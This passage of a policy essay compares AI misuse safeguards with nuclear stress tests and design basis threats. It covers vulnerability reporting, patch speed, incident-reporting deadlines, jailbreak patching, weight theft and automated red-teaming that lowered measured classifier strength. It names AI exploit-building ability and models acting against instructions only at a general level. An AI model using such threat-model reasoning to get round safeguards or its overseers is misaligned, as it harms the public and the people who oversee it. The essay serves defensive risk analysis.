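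VulnCheck also appears to misread about 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic itself listed twice.

VulnCheck also found that attackers have exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. VulnCheck might be right, but a successful head start would produce the same result, since its purpose was to get flaws fixed before anyone used them.

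Its complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down as early as May. In October, Anthropic opened a scanning service that projects can join, and it has sent nearly 5,000 reports without human review to projects that asked for them. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program in which Mythos Preview had found little, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from this service, rated six as low severity, and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic says 94% of findings are real, but that figure covers only the roughly 6,400 that outside security firms have reviewed. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers.

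So the shortage is of people who can judge a report and write a safe fix. Paid staff help. Anthropic's business customers fixed 2,100 flaws in three weeks with an older model, largely because they were repairing their own code. By October, a dedicated project at Red Hat, which sells open-source software to companies, had dealt with 400 flaws, according to *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that in August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly to automate patching. But AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, so somebody still has to review them.

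### Is patching keeping pace with attackers?

The PHP emergency of October 2026 shows how little time defenders can have. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October, after word had leaked early, its developers released urgent fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models.

This may have been an easier case than most. Everybody in the industry knew about it, and PHP's developers had fixes ready. A small project run by one volunteer would get much less attention. Releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to locate the flaw. If attackers need one day to build an attack and a site takes ten days to install the fix, the site is exposed for nine days.

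Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, compares the episode to a flaw in the internet's address system that Dan Kaminsky found in 2008 and that many companies had to fix together. Moussouris expects more such emergencies as people use AI to examine the same basic code. The industry already has a procedure for them but has never had to use it often.

Ordinary repairs are slower. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and users then still have to install the fix. The average presumably leaves out the many flaws that nobody had patched yet.

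Attackers have so far exploited very few of the published flaws credited to Anthropic, so the backlog may not be doing much harm yet. But this is weak evidence of what will happen once models as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits are freely available. Epoch AI thinks people would then have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

### Who has to report a failure, and when?

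Outsiders can respond only if someone tells them. Several laws now require developers to report serious incidents:

| Rule | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| EU code of practice for the AI Act | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | 24 hours for a first warning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
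| New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | 72 hours |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices, and the others cover AI developers.

California's law treats the theft of model weights as a reportable incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. Anyone trying to limit the harm needs to hear about the theft before then. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights is better because it applies whether or not anyone has been hurt, but five days is still slow when a thief can copy the file again in hours.

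Anthropic also promised in June to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to take part in a software-flaw clearinghouse that an executive order had set up that month. These promises could bring warnings sooner than the state laws do, though they bind only one company, which decides what counts as significant.

### What have people rehearsed?

Governments have also begun to plan for AI emergencies. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for agencies to add AI to their existing procedures for responding to cyberattacks. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. Practice has been patchier:

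| Response | Used or rehearsed? |
| --- | --- |
| Patching a jailbreak, withdrawing a model | Used in earnest, June 2026 |
| Emergency fixes for widely used software | Used in earnest, October 2026 |
| Sharing information about attacks on AI systems | Two US discussion exercises in 2024, which led to a government playbook in January 2025 |
| National response to a pandemic | UK's Exercise Pegasus, autumn 2025, not about AI |
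| US–China hotline | No test made public |
| Stolen frontier weights | No government exercise with published results |

Governments and companies have had the most practice with failures they can reverse. Nobody seems to have shown publicly who would decide what in the first day after a theft of model weights: whether the developer would tell its competitors, who would warn hospitals and power companies, and whether vetted defenders would get an unrestricted copy of the model. An exercise on this would cost very little compared with Glasswing. Some of this preparation may already have happened in secret, but hospitals would need to see the plan to practise it.

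### Does planning for failure excuse weak prevention?

Promising to respond quickly is easier than building a strong safeguard, and the promise is hard to check until a safeguard fails. A company could release a model with mediocre classifiers and justify it by promising to patch any jailbreak within a day. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 in June relied partly on monitoring that would quickly detect and shut down successful attacks. A developer can also use a head start for defenders as an excuse to release the next model.

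Anthropic's timing gives this worry some support. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had developed safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to the public. It released Fable 5 a week later. The company may have finished the safeguards in that week, since it had doubled the number of staff working on them, and US government testers later agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by the time of the release had no fix.

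Skipping the preparation wouldn't improve anyone's prevention. Open models will reach similar abilities whatever Anthropic does, and a hospital needs working backups whichever company's model the attacker used. The objection is about how much weight a developer should give its preparation plans when it decides whether a model is safe to release.

A developer should probably get no credit for its response to stolen weights or to a model giving out instructions for a biological weapon, because nothing it does afterwards can undo the harm. If someone uses a model for hacking, a quick suspension or patch can prevent much of the damage, so the developer could reasonably get credit for its response, but only at the speed it has achieved in an unannounced drill.

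## Where does the comparison with nuclear plants break down?

The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi would have been just as high whatever TEPCO had built, but people who attack an AI model adapt their methods to its safeguards, so a flood is a poor analogy for AI misuse. Nuclear regulators plan for deliberate attacks differently from floods, and that approach fits AI better, though not perfectly. Most of the nuclear industry's numerical methods can't be applied to AI because of other differences, mainly the lack of known physics and the ease of copying a model, but the logic of the stress tests still largely applies.

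### Attackers choose the conditions

The measured height of an opening in a nuclear plant's wall stays accurate until someone alters the wall, but an AI safeguard's measured strength can fall sharply even when the safeguard hasn't changed, as it did when Anthropic replaced its older automated attacker with Anvil.

This is a bigger problem for fragility curves, which rely on past attacks, than for stress tests. The stress tests required operators to assume each loss, however unlikely, which makes even more sense when somebody may be trying to cause an unlikely combination of losses.

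Attackers can also be stopped in ways that floods can't. A developer can ban them, the police can arrest them, and the risk of getting caught may deter some people.

### The stress tests' security track

In May 2011, ENSREG and the European Commission split the stress tests into a safety track and a security track. ENSREG had no authority over deliberate attacks, which governments treat as a matter of national security. According to the Council of the European Union's *Report of the Ad hoc Group on Nuclear Security* (2012), the security track's group of national experts sent governments a questionnaire, drew 32 good practices from the answers, and studied five topics in more detail, including cyberattacks and deliberate aircraft crashes. The group did not examine any individual plant, and it found little value in coordinating with the safety track.

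An editorial in the trade publication NEI Magazine (2012) complained that the report had "lots of 'shoulds', but no 'is'". It asked for believable general conclusions, not secret evidence, which seems fair. The nuclear precedent has a gap here, because Europe never published plant-by-plant stress tests against attackers, and deliberate attacks are the closest nuclear counterpart to AI misuse.

An AI stress test would face the same conflict between secrecy and openness, because attackers could use a list of the safeguards whose loss leaves a model unprotected. A developer could give the details to a regulator and publish only the conclusions, but outsiders would then have to trust the regulator.

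The security track's advice on exercises is more useful. The group recommended exercises every three months for a plant's own security staff, every year with the local police, and preferably every 18 to 24 months at national level, with some of them unannounced. The American guidance on portable pumps and generators calls for a drill only every eight years. AI developers would do better to follow the security schedule, since attackers' methods change quickly and unannounced exercises show how long staff really take to respond.

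### Does a design basis threat fit AI better?

For deliberate attacks, the counterpart of a design-basis flood is a design basis threat, a description of the attackers a plant must be able to withstand. The current guide is the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, published in 2021. Its template covers such things as the number of attackers, their equipment and computer skills, and whether an insider helps them. The process runs roughly like this:

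1. Government agencies gather intelligence and list the credible attackers, judging their motives, intentions and abilities.
2. Officials group similar attackers and give each group a realistic combination of traits, not simply the worst of everything.
3. They adjust the result for policy. Caution usually raises the ability they assume, while cost can lower it.
4. They adapt the description to a particular plant and send it to the operator.
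5. The operator works out how such attackers might proceed and designs defences, which the regulator then checks.

The guide warns officials not to leave an attacker out of the design basis threat just because the plant's existing defences would stop them. An operator might later remove those defences if nothing in the design basis threat called for them. The same advice would suit an AI developer tempted to ignore a kind of misuse because its current classifiers block it.

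A design basis threat fits AI misuse better than a flood height does because it describes people and what they can do. AI companies already make similar choices: Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards against misuse are mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources, and RAND's security levels match defences to types of thief. An article in TIME argues that planning for AI misuse focuses too much on a lone terrorist with a virus. If so, the industry has in effect adopted a design basis threat that no public authority chose.

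The main difference is who decides which attackers to defend against. In nuclear security, a government body has the final say, whereas Anthropic itself chose to exclude sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard. The IAEA's process also allows exclusions, but it calls for documented reasons and for caution about dismissing capable attackers just because they seem to lack a motive. Anthropic published its reasons but had no outside authority to accept or reject them.

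Governments also take the main responsibility for attackers too strong for a plant operator to handle. This often includes deliberate aircraft crashes, for which the Council's group still wanted warnings to plants, graded alerts and rehearsed emergency plans. Responsibility is much less clear for AI. Anthropic doesn't promise to keep out state-backed thieves on its own. *After Mythos*, from the American think tank IAPS, recommends that the US National Security Agency offer frontier developers voluntary help with detecting threats. This would be an improvement, but it is weaker than a government's duty to step in.

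A design basis threat also has two weaknesses when applied to AI. One is that it can go out of date between reviews. The IAEA suggests a review about every 12–18 months, much more often than the ten-year maximum interval that European peer reviewers recommended for natural hazards. But OpenAI's ratings of its own frontier models for cyberattack and weapons risks rose from "low" to "medium" in seven months, according to *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), and progress has since become faster. Nuclear plants have this problem too. Case Lackner and Kara (2025) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* that frontier AI may make attackers on nuclear sites more capable, so a plant's own assumptions about them could go out of date.

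One partial solution, from the IAEA's guide, is to agree in advance on several alert levels, each with extra measures ready to use. An AI developer could similarly decide beforehand when to widen its classifiers or restrict access, so that it can act without waiting for a full review.

The comparison's other weakness is scale. Case Lackner and Kara note that attackers would probably need physical access to complete an attack on the most dangerous nuclear facilities. A popular AI model faces many attackers at once, from anywhere, and a method that works for one can spread to the rest. The model's design basis threat would have to describe a population of attackers and how they share methods, which the nuclear template doesn't do.

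### Known physics and proxy tests

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out that operators can monitor a reactor core with a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow. Fairly simple protection devices, which they call guards, can then keep the reactor within safe limits. Nobody knows the equivalent limits for a trained AI model. A general-purpose model also has no fixed operating environment, so engineers can't list its hazards as they would for an autopilot on a particular aircraft.

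A capability threshold therefore depends on proxy tests, such as laboratory questions that stand in for the ability to make a weapon. The nuclear stress tests worked best when estimating how long a reactor would last without power, which operators could do because they knew how much heat its fuel gives off. Because they rely on such proxies, AI developers have no comparable way to calculate the time between a jailbreak and serious harm. An AI stress test might instead resemble the flood and earthquake assessments, which most countries did not carry out as regulators had asked.

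However, understanding the physics of the plant did not prevent the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. The European Commission blamed the underestimate of the tsunami mostly on "human, systemic and organisational factors" in its account of the stress tests, published by EU Monitor. Nuclear engineers understand the inside of a plant far better than anyone understands an AI model, but they have less of an advantage in predicting outside events.

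Some AI safeguards could be as simple as a reactor's. For example, a hardware limit on how much data can leave a server works the same way however capable the model is. Developers can't protect against every danger with devices like this, but they can test them with much more confidence than they can test a classifier, which is itself a trained model that people don't fully understand.

### Missing frequencies

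Nuclear plants commonly have to withstand a natural event expected once in 10,000 years. AI misuse has no record that would support a similar estimate, and any record would go out of date as models and attackers improved. A developer therefore can't multiply the frequency of attacks by the chance of failure to get a reliable yearly risk, or use that risk to judge whether a margin is adequate.

The lack of frequency data matters less than it seems. Nuclear estimates for such rare events often extrapolate from a century of data or less. The stress tests deliberately ignored frequency, and a design basis threat is based on attackers' motives and abilities rather than how often they have attacked. An AI developer can find a cliff edge without frequencies, but it can't say how likely it is to reach one.

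### Copies, repairs and competitors

A flood that disables one nuclear plant usually leaves distant plants dry. But all copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so a jailbreak that works on one is likely to work on the others. This is a common cause failure, like a flood that disables three generators in one basement, on a much larger scale.

Repairs can spread as widely. A developer can patch every copy it runs within hours or weeks, whereas EDF's post-Fukushima upgrades were still unfinished after 15 years. But Bloomfield and Rushby count distributing updates as a risk in itself, citing the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, in which a faulty security update disabled computers around the world. A developer that patches all its copies at once should be able to reverse the patch just as quickly.

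The comparison is weakest for stolen or released model weights, because they can be copied without limit. A government can evacuate the area around a damaged reactor, but there is no equivalent area for copied weights. The last levels of defence in depth, which limit harm after a release, would have to work wherever someone might use a copy.

AI skills can also help repair the damage they cause. A model that can attack software can help the software's owners find and fix flaws, whereas floodwater doesn't help anyone seal a building. Shutting down a reactor and keeping it cool makes an accident less likely, but withdrawing a model can leave some people more exposed, as when security teams lost access to Mythos 5. A stress test for AI should therefore assess what defenders would lose from each countermeasure.

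Competition limits how much one AI developer can reduce the overall danger. A nuclear operator that moves its generators uphill makes its own plant safer whatever other operators do. But suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack, and five equally capable models have 20 of these users each. If one developer blocks its 20 users and they all switch to another model, that developer contributes less to the danger, but 100 people still get help.

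The public's safety margin depends on the least protected model that can do serious harm. A stress test of one company can't measure that margin, so a regulator would need to test several. One developer's restraint can still delay the risk if its competitors are behind, but it doesn't limit how large the risk can become.

### Scholars who borrow from nuclear safety

Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, argue that layered defence suits any technology that is complex, costly when it fails, and exposed to uncertain threats. Nuclear power and AI both qualify. They cite a 1961 accident in which an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. Three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb stopped protecting it, and only the last prevented a detonation.

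The example supports having several layers, but it also shows that one event can remove most of them. Ee and colleagues think cybersecurity offers AI developers a richer set of methods than nuclear power does, including catalogues of the techniques attackers use. They are probably right about misuse, because cybersecurity has long dealt with opponents who adapt. But they warn that a method based on attackers covers only attacks, so developers would still need other methods for accidents and for models that act against their instructions.

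*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) notes that nuclear operators can be liable for harm that outsiders cause if the operator's security was inadequate, and proposes similar responsibility for AI companies. This would give a developer a reason to guard its weights even when theft would mostly hurt other people. The paper also cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before 2011, which fits TEPCO's handling of its 15 m estimate.

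Kierans and colleagues compare AI with civilian reactors, not nuclear weapons, and acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a reactor accident. They also draw on aviation, health care and cybersecurity. Their liability proposal has limits because a court may struggle to establish which model an attacker used, and no company could pay for the worst outcomes. They point out that the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for nuclear accidents, limits what the industry pays but not the harm it could cause. Liability is therefore more promising for thefts and moderate harms than for a catastrophe.

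### The case against borrowing

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies use the language of safety engineering without its rigor. They focus on military AI, but three of their arguments also apply to capability thresholds.

**AI companies have changed what safety engineering terms mean.** In traditional engineering, a safety case shows that a system meets a target already set for a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise Google DeepMind for using a safety case to help produce the target. At the strictest level in their example of traditional targets, a protective system may fail no more than 0.01% of the times it is needed. Safeguards against AI misuse fail far more often than this when attackers adapt, so borrowed terms could suggest far more assurance than anyone has. The same criticism would apply to an AI "stress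 test" that let developers skip the difficult questions.

**Capability tests don't identify hazards.** A hazard depends on where and how people use a system, so a general test of ability can't show that a particular use is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly find that AI safety frameworks neglect hazard analysis. This objection is strong for a model that controls weapons or infrastructure, but weaker for misuse, where the user's ability to cause harm is part of the hazard. Nuclear security also begins by asking what attackers can do. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that systematic safety thinking can improve capability tests. They also describe many concerns about AI capabilities as speculative, but concerns about cyberattacks no longer are, given the exploits Mythos Preview has built.

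**Companies should not decide how much risk the public accepts.** Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. He suggested that the risk from nuclear power should not exceed about 100 deaths per million people a year, similar to the everyday risks people accept. That would allow 5,000 deaths a year in a country of 50 million. Choosing such a limit is a political decision, even though engineers can estimate whether a technology meets it.

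This is their best argument, and AI companies have no good answer to it, since they largely choose their own thresholds even under the new laws. But Khlaaf and Myers West make nuclear decisions sound more democratic than they often are. TEPCO and its regulator postponed action on the tsunami estimate without a public debate, and three American commissioners decided the 2019 rule on coping equipment. Those failures are a reason to improve public oversight of AI rather than leave decisions to the companies.

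### Which lessons survive?

Several nuclear methods depend on physics or long records, so AI developers can't simply copy them. Other methods require only that a system has layers of protection and that those layers might fail.

| Nuclear practice | What it depends on | Does it carry over to AI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculating coping time | A known rate of heating | Only partly: drills can time the response, but the time until harm is a guess |
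| Requiring a fixed multiple of the design load | An agreed unit of load | Not for general capability |
| Setting a goal for failures per year | Records of rare events | Not reliably |
| Assuming each protection has failed | Doubt about the protections | Yes |
| Looking for one cause that disables several layers | More than one layer | Yes, and attackers make it more important |
| Protecting coping measures from the event that makes them necessary | Knowing what that event could disable | Yes, though after a theft most of them lie outside the company |
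| Letting a public authority define the attackers | A government with enough expertise | Yes, with more frequent updates |

Other fields also use the practices that carry over to AI, and a developer could have learned most of them from cybersecurity. The European stress tests add a record of what happened when regulators made a whole industry answer the same questions by a deadline, including which questions went unanswered.
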